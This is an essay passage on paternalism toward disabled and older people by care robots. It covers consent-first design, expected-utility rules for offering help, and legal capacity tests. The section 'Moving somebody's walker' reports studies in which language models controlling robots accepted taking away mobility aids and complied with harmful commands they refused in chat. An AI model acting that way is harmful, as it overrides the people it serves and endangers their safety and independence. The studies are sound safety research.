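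People with disabilities have raised this worry themselves. Savage and Curran (2023), in *Disability Rights and Robotics*, brought together 25 people, including young people and adults with experience of disability, family carers, students and academics, to try out robots and discuss disability rights. The young people wanted to know whether a robot would understand someone who uses software to speak. The project also unintentionally excluded some of its own members when the pandemic moved it online, because the new arrangements required a connection they didn't have. It ended abruptly for them, although nobody had judged them incapable.

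Robert Goodin reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) begins with duties that most people accept, such as those of parents to children and doctors to patients. Goodin argues that vulnerability explains these duties better than the usual account, that people take them on voluntarily. In his view, when one person's interests depend heavily on what another does, the other has a special responsibility to protect those interests. If vulnerability is the basis, the responsibility can extend to strangers, and it grows with the difference one's actions make.

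This gives the railway duties it might not want. If it replaces its platform staff with a robot, passengers who used to ask a guard now depend on the robot, and the company has made itself more responsible for them. If they then went without help, the company would have a poor defense in saying that it didn't want to presume they needed it.

But a duty to notice need doesn't require assuming it. A robot that approached everyone who looked frail would mostly bother people who wanted no help, as in the example of the thousand travelers. A robot that was attentive in Tronto's sense would instead go to the man who has been standing in front of the broken elevator, or to the passenger whose question it cut off.

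### Where the two sides meet

Tronto's last phase of care brings care ethics close to the disability critique. For her, being responsive means considering another person's position as that person expresses it. Imagining oneself in that position isn't enough, since a sighted engineer who closes his eyes for a minute will probably conclude that blind people need someone to hold on to. On this account, the robot gave bad care when it took the woman by the elbow, because it acted on what it detected without then taking account of how she received the help.

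The critics also see a place for care. Ghosh and colleagues cite Tronto's later book *Caring Democracy* for the principle that others should promote a disabled person's autonomy as far as possible. They also describe community care, in which disabled people meet one another's daily needs without a professional in charge. They accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, as caregivers of people with dementia may have to do for safety. Jang and colleagues treat choosing to rely on others as fully equal to doing things alone.

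Both sides also want the people affected to have a say before a robot arrives. In *Repensar la robótica y la inteligencia artificial*, Vallès-Peris (2021) draws on care ethics to call for including those involved in care in the debate, with permanent public scrutiny of how health services design and introduce robots. Savage and Curran's group included among its questions a right to refuse a robot, which would have settled María's case at the outset.

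### Who defines the need

The disagreement starts when a person and the people around her describe her need differently. María says she needs to be left alone, while Matthew says she needs someone to know within minutes if she has another stroke. Goodin's principle partly supports Matthew, because if the robot is there, her survival may depend on whether he responds. But María also has an interest in running her own home, which is vulnerable to Matthew's actions too. Under the principle, he should protect her interests, but it provides no way to rank them.

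Jang and colleagues would let María rank them. Their view is harder to apply to people who can't do so. Somebody has to interpret what Kittay's daughter wants, and Kittay, who has watched her for decades, is likely to do it better than a stranger relying on a theory of sovereignty. Savage and Curran recognized this kind of knowledge when they included family carers as researchers alongside disabled people. Disability scholars reasonably fear that families and professionals will then speak just as confidently for people who can speak for themselves.

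Kubota and colleagues describe a hard intermediate case in which a person with dementia refuses to bathe. If the caregiver respects the refusal, the person may get a urinary tract infection, or other people may start to avoid them. If the caregiver uses force, the person loses control over something very intimate. Caregivers have imagined robots that would get people to wash or eat, or stop them from going out alone. According to Kubota and colleagues, independence and privacy often come second to preventing harm in practice. A robot bought by the caregiver will probably have the same priorities unless somebody deliberately changes them.

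Good intentions don't settle the dispute. Ghosh and colleagues build kindness into their definition of ableist paternalism, so it can't serve as an excuse. Tronto's third phase of care requires competence, so someone who means well but does the job badly hasn't cared well. Goodin's principle concerns how one's actions affect other people's interests. The two sides still differ over blame and repair. A care ethicist has more reason to treat Matthew's worry as the start of a good relationship that has gone wrong, and to look for a way to keep him involved. A critic who starts from structures of power will point out that disabled people have often been told "we were only worried about you."

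Some critics hold that paternalism is inherently disrespectful because it expresses the view that the other person is inferior or childlike. The philosopher Linda Barclay argues in *Paternalism, Supportive Decision Making and Expressive Respect* that making a decision for someone with a cognitive disability isn't disrespectful in principle. This seems right. If respect always required leaving a decision to the person, there would be no respectful way to treat somebody who couldn't make it, which is an insulting thing to imply about people with severe disabilities. A nurse can choose a warm sweater for a man with advanced dementia without suggesting that he matters less than she does.

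Barclay's point doesn't justify what the station robot does. The nurse acts because the man can't choose a sweater, whereas the robot acts because a woman is carrying a cane, which is no evidence that she can't choose a route. For people who can state their needs, the critics have the stronger argument about who should define those needs, and the care ethicists are right that someone has to be paying attention when people state them.

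### Autonomy ahead of safety

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, show what a robot might do if its designers accepted this conclusion. They wrote for a European project that was adapting Care-O-bot, a household robot that can fetch things, remind its user of appointments and register a fall. Their framework contains six values:

- autonomy, being able to set one's own goals and choose the means;
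- independence, being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, having access to the means of reaching them;
- safety, being readily able to avoid pain or harm;
- privacy, being able to pursue one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, seeing friends and family often and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

Autonomy normally takes priority when these values conflict. Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy from independence, as Jang and colleagues do twelve years later. A man who chooses to be a sailor but owns no boat has made an autonomous choice, though he depends on a shipping company to carry it out. An old woman who needs someone to lift her shopping is in much the same position.

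Their argument for this ranking is that an older person is still an adult. A middle-aged man who relies on his daughter for meals and laundry can see whomever he likes, even if she disapproves. Anyone who wants to give his eighty-year-old neighbor less freedom has to name something about being eighty that makes her less able to run her life. Stiff knees don't make her less able, and ordinary forgetfulness isn't enough either, because nobody takes decisions away from forgetful people of thirty.

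Sorell and Draper argue that most risks an older person takes aren't life-threatening, so the fact that a dead person has no autonomy doesn't justify always putting safety first. If she would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walker, they think a care robot should let her get up and let her switch off its reminders about the walker. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want a high threshold for stepping in, because a robot that prevented every possible injury would leave her very little to decide.

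They also give her the authority to decide what counts as an emergency. Someone who falls and can get up may not want an outsider to know. This favors a wearable alarm that she presses herself, rather than a sensor that calls for help on its own. If a bathtub overflows, the robot can shut off the water and ask her what to do next, without telling anyone else.

There are exceptions. A robot should refuse to drop its user from a high balcony even if she has fully considered the request, because it normally couldn't tell whether she had. Sorell and Draper also say it should sometimes report a fall against her wishes, but they don't specify when. This second exception is in tension with her right to decide what an emergency is. The two are compatible if the robot reports a fall when she is unconscious or badly hurt and keeps quiet when she is sitting up and telling it to.

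Another part of the paper is harder to reconcile with putting autonomy first. Engineers on the project wanted Care-O-bot to show displeasure when its user was impatient or too insistent, to help people who rarely see anyone keep up their social skills. Sorell and Draper think this might be justified as a kind of therapy even if the older person doesn't like it much, provided the designers have consulted older people as a group. But if a woman may refuse a walker and risk a fall, she should surely also be allowed to snap at a robot. The feature resembles teaching a child to say please, and by Ghosh and colleagues' definition it would be robot-mediated paternalism, since it is meant to benefit a user who doesn't want it.

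Carers might complain that the framework leaves out their hard work. If a mother's risky choices end in a broken hip, her daughter may spend the next year looking after her. Sorell and Draper aren't persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden their carers, and they place the burden of proof on carers who want to overrule an older person's choices. But they limit this answer to people with moderate physical disabilities and nearly intact cognition. María's forgetfulness alone wouldn't exclude her from this group, and if she belongs to it, the framework supports her refusal.

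### Older people who don't consider themselves disabled

The eighty-year-old man may be surprised that an argument about disability includes him, since he might say he is merely old. Sorell and Draper describe older people and disabled people as overlapping groups with overlapping issues, and they doubt that conclusions about one group simply apply to the other. Ghosh and colleagues use an older woman, María, as their central case of paternalism toward disabled people, but they don't mention whether she considers herself disabled.

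Most of the critique applies to him even if he doesn't consider himself disabled, because ableist paternalism depends on how others perceive someone. Sorell and Draper's argument also applies, since it relies only on his being an adult. If the robot hides a train from him only because of his age, "ageist" is the more accurate word, but the objection is the same.

The parts of the critique that concern leadership and identity apply less easily. Jang and colleagues interpret their evidence from the standpoint of disability justice, which Just Tech's *Un Just Care* describes as an activist movement led by trans disabled people and queer disabled people of color. We can't presume that its activists speak for a retired bus driver who has never heard of it, so a railway that wants to know how its robot should treat him has to ask people like him as well. Insisting that he call himself disabled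 for the sake of his rights would also be a mistake. Savage and Curran describe an earlier project in which young people rejected the term "disabled young people" and wanted to be called "young people", because they had the same hopes as anyone else their age.

### Children

The critique needs more adjustment for children, because adults may overrule them in ways that would be unacceptable between adults. A six-year-old, for example, doesn't get to decide whether to cross the tracks. Jang and colleagues' question is still useful, because a child can have a say in how she gets help even when she can't refuse it. The children with the smartwatches had opinions about whether to work on their goals alone or with their parents, and the system didn't need to ignore those opinions to keep them safe.

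Disabled children also face restrictions that other children don't. Savage and Curran note that where the medical model of disability dominates, professionals discuss disabled young people's needs instead of their right to a full life. They also note that studies of young people's rights rarely include disabled young people. Comparing disabled children with others of the same age is a reasonable way to find these restrictions. Suppose the railway lets twelve-year-olds travel alone, but the robot stops a twelve-year-old in a wheelchair and calls a guard. Age can't explain the difference, so stopping the child is ableist paternalism.

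A disabled child may still need more protection than her classmates in some situations. A girl with epilepsy should have someone watching her closely in a swimming pool, because a seizure in the water could drown her, but she can sit with her friends on the train home without that supervision.

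## Designs that ask before helping

A robot can ask passengers what they need instead of assuming it. In an *ask-first design*, the system offers an adjustment and acts only if the person accepts. The offer can come from a settings menu, a sign at the entrance or a robot that approaches the passenger. Only some of these designs begin with a guess about the passenger.

### Who starts the change

Andriella and colleagues use *customization* only for changes the user specifies. They also describe two kinds of change that the robot starts. In *adaptation*, the robot responds to its surroundings or to what is true of people in general. In *personalization*, it responds to a lasting model of one user, which it keeps updating. Andriella and colleagues offer these terms as a shared vocabulary, not a strict taxonomy, since all three may occur in one conversation.

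A setting is the clearest example of customization. If the woman with the cane sets the railway's app to read every timetable aloud, nobody has to guess that she is blind, and the railway doesn't need to know. But a setting doesn't help a visitor with six minutes to change trains, who won't open a menu to find it.

The railway can avoid that problem by showing everyone the same options, whatever their age. Every ticket machine could start by offering larger text, spoken output and a call to a member of staff. The passenger still makes the choice, so this remains customization. But the offer has to reach people through more than one sense, because someone who can't read the screen won't find a silent button marked "read aloud".

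A passenger can also signal that she may want help without choosing a particular kind. The best-known signal is the Sunflower lanyard, a green ribbon with yellow flowers. It indicates only that the wearer has a hidden disability and may need some help or a little more time. A leaflet from Hidden Disabilities Sunflower (2020) explains that there is no list of qualifying conditions and that the lanyard doesn't entitle anyone to skip a line. At the University of Technology Sydney, people can wear one without disclosing medical information. The university also gives trained supporters their own lanyard or badge so people can see whom to approach.

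The Sunflower lanyard doesn't show what the disability is or exactly what support the person may need, according to Blueprint's *The Sunflower and hidden disabilities* (2026), an article from New Zealand. A robot that notices one therefore still has to ask. It could easily misuse the signal by storing "disabled" in a log file, when the wearer only agreed to alert station staff. It would also be a mistake to assume that everyone without a lanyard has declined help.

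In the last two designs, the robot offers help without being asked, either because it observes a difficulty, such as a passenger waiting at a broken elevator, or because someone looks old or disabled. Andriella and colleagues' terms don't distinguish these cases, since both count as adaptation. The difference still matters to a passenger with a cane, because an offer prompted by the cane is about her rather than her situation.

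### Acting, asking or waiting

Once the robot is allowed to start the change, it needs a rule for when to do so. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a well-known one. The paper describes LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email software. LookOut used the text of an open message to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it waited, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in a calendar entry without asking.

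Horvitz chose among these by *expected utility*, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. His version needs six utilities, but a simpler one shows how it works. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants help, *b* the benefit of help she wants, *c* the cost of acting when she doesn't want it, and *a* the cost of being asked. The values are:

- acting: pb − (1 − p)c
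- asking: pb − a
- waiting: 0

Asking avoids the harm *c*, because someone who doesn't want help can say no. But everyone who is asked bears the burden *a*, including those who say yes. The formula assumes that people answer truthfully and that a delay of a few seconds doesn't make help less useful.

Suppose wanted help is worth b = 10, unwanted help loses c = 6, and asking loses a = 1. At the invented station, 20% of frail-looking travelers and 4% of the others want help. For a frail-looking traveler, acting is worth 2 − 4.8 = −2.8 and asking is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot should ask. For anyone else, acting is worth −5.36 and asking is worth 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so it should wait. With these numbers, the robot asks instead of giving unwanted help, but only people who look frail have to answer.

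That result depends on the burden of asking. A sign and a regular announcement, "Help is available at the blue desk", interrupt people much less than a robot that stops in front of them. If this lowers *a* to 0.1, the offer is worth 1.9 for a frail-looking traveler and 0.3 for anyone else, so the railway should offer help to everyone. The table applies the same values to all 1,000 travelers, including the 30 who stood at the broken elevator, 18 of whom wanted help.

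| Who gets the offer | Want help | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, one by one | 48 | 480 − 1,000 = −520 |
| The 50 who look frail | 10 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| The 30 at the broken elevator | 18 | 180 − 30 = 150 |
| All 1,000, by sign and announcement | 48 | 480 − 100 = 380 |

The last row assumes that everyone who wants help takes up the standing offer. This is optimistic, given how reluctant San Martin and colleagues' participants were to ask. The standing offer still does better than approaching frail-looking travelers if about a third of those who want help use it, and better than the offer at the elevator if slightly more than half do. A railway can also make the standing offer and let the robot approach people who seem stuck despite the sign.

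With the original numbers, asking is better than waiting when *p* is above a/b, or 10%, and acting is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − a/c, or about 83%. The wheelchair user who told interviewers that he wants offered help about 70% of the time falls between these thresholds, so the robot should ask even him. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. The same option would be useful in a robot, because a railway engineer has little idea how much a blind passenger minds an interruption.

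The rule can also favor making trivial adjustments without asking. If an unwanted change, such as slightly larger text on a screen, does at most half a point of harm, then acting at *p* = 0.2 is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points, compared with 1 point for asking. Requests for permission before every such change would be tiresome.

### Why permission isn't only a cost

The problem arises above the upper threshold. Suppose that 90% of passengers with white canes who pause near the ticket hall want to be guided. Acting is then worth 9 − 0.6 = 8.4 and asking is worth 8, so by this calculation the robot should take the woman by the elbow without asking. Raising *c* could prevent this, but however high it is set, there is still some probability above which the robot should grab people.

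*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, makes permission a requirement that no benefit can outweigh. The system first discards every action it has no permission for, along with any whose chance of severe harm is above a set limit. It then compares the value of the remaining options, which always include staying silent when the system is free to choose. When permission is uncertain, the system may not carry out the action, but it may still ask.

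In Tang and colleagues' design, the system keeps two records. One is its *belief* about what the user wants, which it updates with everything she does. The other is a *ledger* of permissions, which lists what the system may do, to what, for which purpose and until when. The ledger changes only when the user verifiably consents, alters the terms or withdraws permission. A passenger who has let a robot carry her bag five times probably wants it carried again, but under this scheme she hasn't authorized the robot to carry it a sixth time.

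The scheme also requires separate consent for each action. If the woman agrees to have the robot accompany her to platform 6, it may roll alongside her, but it must ask again before touching her elbow.

Two further points in the survey concern when to ask. A question has no informational value if the answer wouldn't change what the system does, so a robot shouldn't ask whether someone wants the elevator when it has already decided to take him there, although the question might still be polite. Waiting usually has a higher value than the zero it gets in the simple formula, because the robot can watch for another minute and offer help later. This is a reason to wait when a passenger has only just stopped walking.

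### Moving somebody's walker

Permission matters most when a robot handles something a person needs to get around. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) had four chatbots rate a list of jobs for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. The only harmful job that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids. Microsoft's Copilot accepted no other harmful job, while ChatGPT accepted eight in total and HuggingChat ten.

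The prompt didn't mention permission. A nurse may properly fold a wheelchair away after helping its owner into bed, so a model might have assumed permission here. But Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should do this only if the user has given permission directly or the setting guarantees it. Many wheelchair users compare breaking the chair to breaking their legs, and without the chair, the user can't leave.

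This result is dated, since the chatbots were versions available in December 2023. Each rated the list only once under these instructions, and none controlled a robot. Newer tests are much larger, and their results are mixed. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. On average, the models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4% of the time. Newer models did better, and the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Most groups of models found it harder to refuse unauthorized changes to medical devices, the category closest to taking a wheelchair, than many of the other harmful instructions.

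A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still comply when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), seven models refused 73% of harmful requests made as text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request made as text but none in its trials on a real robot.

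Harm can also come from an innocent request, such as "clear the floor by the bed" when a walker is standing there. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven similar tasks, in which the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous. One instruction is to move a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of cases when they only described what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Three open-weight models account for the increase. The three closed models showed no measurable change, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% throughout.

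In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. Models were also about twice as likely to give in to an insistent human when controlling a robot as when answering in chat. A robot may therefore recognize that a walker belongs to someone and still move it without the owner's permission when a hurried relative repeats the request. But none of the eleven tasks involves a mobility aid, so Alt's results don't show how today's models would handle one. An easy way to test this directly would be to compare the same request with the owner's permission, without it, and with somebody else's permission.

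### Confirmation before movement

In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four adults in their seventies and eighties about a cabinet with motorized drawers and a cart that carries things around the house. After watching videos of the furniture, the participants often said they wanted to be asked before a drawer closed or the cart moved, especially to avoid surprises and injuries. One also wanted to set the speed of the drawers so as not to be startled, and another wanted the cart to announce where it was going.

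The participants wanted some help to come without a question first. All four wanted the cart to come by itself when both their hands were full, and two wanted the medicine drawer to open, with a spoken reminder, when a dose was due. These exceptions are reasonable because a person carrying a laundry basket can't press a button, and someone who has agreed to a reminder at eight o'clock has in effect already given permission. One participant wanted the cart to come as a seat only on request.

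Four people can't represent older adults in general, and these four judged the furniture from videos without using it, so their answers are best read as things to test. But the answers fit Tang and colleagues' scheme well, since a user can grant permission for a recurring situation in advance and withdraw it later.

### Wording the question

A question can insult someone who would welcome the help. A passenger asked "Do you need help because you can't see?" has to discuss her eyesight with a machine in public. Asking about the task is better, because that is all the robot needs to know.

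| Asks about or assumes a condition | Asks about the task |
|---|---|
| "Can you see the board?" | "Should I read the departures aloud?" |
| "You look lost. Are you confused?" | "Which platform are you looking for?" |
| "Stairs are hard for you, so follow me." | "The elevator is out of order. Would you like another way up?" |
| "Is there an adult with you?" | "Where would you like to travel?" |
| "I'll keep this simple for you." | "Do you want the equations in a form your screen reader can speak?" |
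| "You won't need your walker now." | "May I move your walker to the wall? You could still reach it." |

Each question on the right names one action and lets the person refuse without giving a reason. Several would make sense to any passenger, so the robot could ask them of everyone at the same spot. This matters because if the robot offers to read the departures only to people with canes, they will soon work out that it approached them because of their canes, however carefully it words the offer.

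Even a well-worded offer of help can hurt a little, as the office workers in Harari and Amir's experiments expected. That is another reason to make offers that don't single anyone out.

### Taking no for an answer

A LookOut user could refuse help by saying something like "no", "not now" or "go away", or by closing the message, and the program's animated assistant would nod and disappear. If the user didn't answer, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and left. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply.

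The station robot should also treat silence as a reason to withdraw, never as a yes, but it shouldn't withdraw too fast. LookOut stayed longer when help seemed more likely to be welcome or when it heard the user say "hmmm". The passenger who types his answers into speech software needs extra time too, and before leaving, the robot could tell him where to find it.

The expected-utility rule is a poor guide to whether a robot should ask again the day after a refusal. Suppose the robot treats its 20% estimate as if it had already met the frail-looking commuter five times and she had wanted help once. After *n* refusals, its estimate falls to 1/(5 + n). Asking remains worthwhile while the estimate is above 10%, so the robot stops only after five refusals.

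People would find a human helper like that exhausting. The calculation goes wrong because it treats her refusal only as evidence of what she wants, when "please don't ask me again" is an instruction. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the instruction belongs in the ledger, where a single refusal is enough. She might be refusing only for today, so the robot could let her choose between "not now" and "never". She should be able to change her mind as easily as she said no.

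To remember a woman's refusal, the robot has to recognize her. If it does so by her face, the railway must keep a biometric record of someone who asked only to be left alone. It would be better to let her carry the refusal as a setting on her phone or travel card that signals nearby robots not to approach. If she has no such setting, the robot could remember her until she leaves the station and then delete the record. Andriella and colleagues describe selective forgetting as useful in its own right, since old data can entrench assumptions about someone who has changed.

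People can also tire of giving the same permission repeatedly. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) gives the example of a home assistant that only suggests a lighting change the first time a situation arises. After seeing the user's preference repeatedly, it makes the change by itself. This personalization seems fine for lighting, but past approvals don't give a robot permission to touch a person or move her belongings without asking. After she has said yes three times, the robot can ask whether she wants the same help every time, so that any routine is one she has agreed to.

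Engineers can't learn everything they need from refusals. Tang and colleagues point out that a system sees when someone rejects a bad offer, but when it stays silent, it doesn't find out whether anyone needed help. If the railway rewards its robot for accepted offers, the robot will learn to approach people who readily say yes, and it could miss a hesitant passenger who would have been glad of the help.

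### Answers that aren't spoken

An ask-first design excludes people if it understands only one kind of answer. Lee and colleagues recommend checking for errors across different speech patterns and bodies, including people with mobility aids. They also recommend providing other ways to respond when speech recognition fails, such as buttons in an app. At the station, passengers could answer with a large yes or no on the screen, pictures of the choices, a nod, or their own communication device.

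The robot should ask the passenger, not her companion. An interpreter or friend can pass on what she wants, but the robot shouldn't accept the friend's answer merely because it comes faster. Offering two concrete options ("stairs or elevator?") helps some people who find open questions hard, and it also helps with passengers who tend to agree with whatever someone proposes. If a passenger seems to be doing this, the robot can ask again with the order reversed. If she picks the last option both times, she hasn't really chosen.

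Consent also has to last as long as the help does. A man who accepted a guide at the entrance may pull away, stop walking or turn his head toward another exit, and each is a reason to stop and ask again. A robot that waits for the word "stop" will miss refusals from people who don't use words. Asking first doesn't work with someone who can't express a choice about the matter in any form.

### Consent to the guess itself

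Even if the robot never acts without a passenger's permission, it has already guessed something about her by the time it crosses the hall to her, and she hasn't agreed to that.

Some evidence suggests that people want a say over what a machine concludes about them. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025), 200 people watched four videos of a robot assisting a human coach. They knew the client had already agreed to let the robot use data from an activity tracker. In two videos, the robot asked the client to approve its conclusions before sharing them with the coach. One conclusion was that a calendar entry for a date night might indicate "an intimate activity". Participants rated these two videos higher for trust and respect for privacy. Whether the robot explained more or spoke up unprompted made no significant difference.

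The researchers used only four of the eight possible combinations of the three features, so they can't fully separate the effect of asking from a joint effect of the other two. The study also concerns sharing a guess, which comes after making one. Nilgar and colleagues cite advice from an earlier study of voice assistants to avoid too many requests for consent while giving people a real chance to refuse. A robot that asked everyone at the door for permission to look at them would make too many requests.

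European law already restricts some of these guesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only by deduction. A record that links an identifiable passenger to the label "blind" therefore probably needs another exception or her explicit consent, which she doesn't give by walking past a sign about cameras.

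The regulation's list of sensitive data includes biometric data used to identify a particular person, but not age. The stricter rule for sensitive data therefore doesn't apply to a camera that estimates the eighty-year-old man's age without identifying him, though the ordinary rules on personal data may still apply. It does apply to a robot that recognizes the commuter's face to respect her refusal, which is one more reason to store the refusal on her phone.

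The EU's AI Act restricts *biometric categorization*, which means using bodily or behavioral data to sort people into categories. It bans systems that do this to deduce someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and disability aren't on the list, so the ban doesn't cover a robot that looks for old or disabled passengers. Sorting people by other sensitive or protected characteristics counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, though a 2026 amendment postponed these until December 2027. Disability probably qualifies as such a characteristic. Age is less certain, because the Act's introductory text refers to the privacy regulation's list of sensitive data, which doesn't include age.

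Organizations that use biometric categorization must also tell the people exposed to it, though telling people does not amount to asking them. The rules may not cover software that detects only white canes, because a cane is an object and not a biometric trait like gait, even though it reveals more about a passenger's health than her gait does.

A standing offer of help to everyone avoids most of these problems. If every passenger hears that the machine can read the timetable aloud, the railway doesn't need to categorize or label passengers, or record who accepted.

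### The right to decline

Asking is pointless if the person can't safely refuse. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act states that it doesn't require a disabled person to accept any accommodation, aid or service she doesn't want. Similarly, under federal transportation rules, an operator can't make a disabled passenger sit in the priority seats or bring an attendant. It also can't deny her the ordinary service because it runs a special one, as long as she can use the ordinary one.

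The woman with the cane may therefore turn down the escort and take the stairs. The railway may still offer one, because the rule lets her refuse help but doesn't forbid offering it. Designers should make sure that declining help changes nothing else, including the ticket, the price and the choice of trains. If a robot withheld the platform number after she said "no, thank you", she would have to accept help in order to travel.

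The right has limits in employment, where a worker who turns down an accommodation she needs for the essential parts of her job may no longer count as qualified for it. The commuter with dwarfism also can't simply rely on the rule about attendants, because the robot classified her as a child and demanded an adult for that reason. She would first have to establish with the robot or a member of staff that she is thirty-five.

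## When protecting someone without consent is justified

A robot can't get permission from a passenger who is unconscious or who will be in front of a train before he can answer. Even a clear answer may mean little if the passenger doesn't know about the danger. Philosophers and lawmakers have long argued about when one person may protect another without consent, and their most common example involves a bridge.

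### The man at the bridge

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so a warning wouldn't help. May a bystander hold him back by force?

A *soft paternalist* thinks a passerby may stop a man from crossing a dangerous bridge, but only to find out whether he knows it is dangerous. Once he understands the danger, the decision is his, even if he means to kill himself. A *hard paternalist* thinks it is sometimes right to keep him off the bridge even then.

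The term "soft paternalism" comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes an early formula of his that allows the state to stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. In Mill's example, a man starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. He wants to reach the other bank and hasn't chosen to risk falling into the river, so a bystander who stops him briefly probably serves his plan. If the bystander overrules him after he has heard the facts, the bystander's judgment replaces his own.

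Soft and hard paternalism can both begin with a hand on a man's arm, but they differ in what happens after he answers. A robot that can't understand his answer and let go in response therefore can't practice soft paternalism, whatever its designers intended.

*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a later paper by Arneson, concludes that Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism are the best available but fail. Feinberg objected that hard paternalists put a person's good above her right to decide, and Arneson doubts that this ranking is wrong. The encyclopedia entry also describes an argument for intervention based on agreement. Because people know they are subject to depression, they would agree in advance to short interventions against suicide, long enough to find out whether they are depressed and to try to treat it.

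A railway can program its robot without settling this dispute. No robot can tell within seconds whether a man has made an informed decision to die, so even a soft paternalist would let it intervene at the platform edge. A person on the tracks also endangers others, which gives the railway a non-paternalistic reason to intervene. The dispute matters more for small risks. A hard paternalist could try to defend hiding the four-minute connection from the eighty-year-old man, but a soft paternalist couldn't, because the robot has time to tell him that the change is tight.

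### A legal test of capacity

Soft paternalists need a way to tell whether a choice is really the person's own. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides a test based on *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time.

The Act presumes that everyone has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help him decide have failed. Anything others then do for him must be in his best interests, and they must first consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

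A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, makes him unable to decide the matter at the time. He is unable to decide if he can't do any one of the following:

1. understand the relevant information, with simple language or pictures if those help;
2. retain it, though a short time can be enough;
3. use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
4. communicate the decision by any means.

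The test applies to one decision at a time, so a woman who can't understand the terms of a mortgage may still be able to choose which train to take.

Section 2(3) is directly relevant to machines that judge people by their looks. Under it, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely by reference to a person's age or appearance, or to a condition or behavior that might lead others to "unjustified assumptions". Section 4 applies the same limit to judgments about best interests. Because of the word "merely", a bewildered expression can still be a reason to ask a question, but it can't establish a lack of capacity on its own.

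### An older man near the platform edge

Suppose the robot sees the 80-year-old man standing close to the edge of platform 3, looking from side to side with one hand out. Its software labels him "confused". A train that doesn't stop at the station is approaching.

Neither his age nor his expression shows that he lacks capacity. He may have dropped his glasses or missed an announcement. He only has to decide whether to stand there now, and the robot can tell him what he needs to know in one sentence: "A fast train is coming, please step back." It should also flash the warning on its screen in case he can't hear. If he steps back, the robot doesn't need to assess his capacity. If he replies that he knows and is looking for his hat, he has understood, even if it's unwise to look there. The railway can still enforce its rule about standing behind the line, as it would with anyone.

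If he doesn't react and the train is ten seconds away, the robot could roll between him and the edge. Under section 6 this is *restraint*, which includes restricting someone's movement even if he doesn't resist. Whoever restrains him must reasonably believe it necessary to prevent harm to him, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Blocking his way for ten seconds easily seems proportionate, but keeping him away from an empty track for twenty minutes would be much harder to defend.

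The Act fits robots imperfectly. It protects helpers from liability if they have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the other person lacks capacity and reasonably believe that the person does. For a robot, a court would presumably have to consider the beliefs of the people who programmed or supervised it. The protection also covers only acts connected with care or treatment, and blocking a stranger on a platform may be neither.

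More basically, a man who simply didn't hear the announcement doesn't lack capacity under the Act, because he has no impairment of the mind or brain. Like the man at the bridge, he lacks a fact, and soft paternalism allows a brief stop for that reason. The robot could therefore follow a rule to block anyone who is moving into the path of a train and hasn't responded to a warning, without needing to judge the person's mind. Under this rule, it could stop both him and a student looking at her phone without guessing about either one's age or health.

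### The UN committee's stronger view

The Act lets other people decide for someone who fails its test. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN's disability convention, rejects this. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets the convention's Article 12 on equality before the law, separates *legal capacity*, the power to hold and exercise rights, from *mental capacity*, a person's skill at making decisions. In the committee's view, poor decision-making skills, real or perceived, never justify taking away legal capacity.

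The committee objects to removing someone's legal capacity because of a diagnosis or because a decision seems bad, and the Act's principles guard against both. But the committee rejects functional tests like the Act's, which assess whether someone can understand and weigh information. It argues that people apply these tests in ways that discriminate against disabled people, and that the tests rely on the false assumption that an assessor can see accurately into another person's mind.

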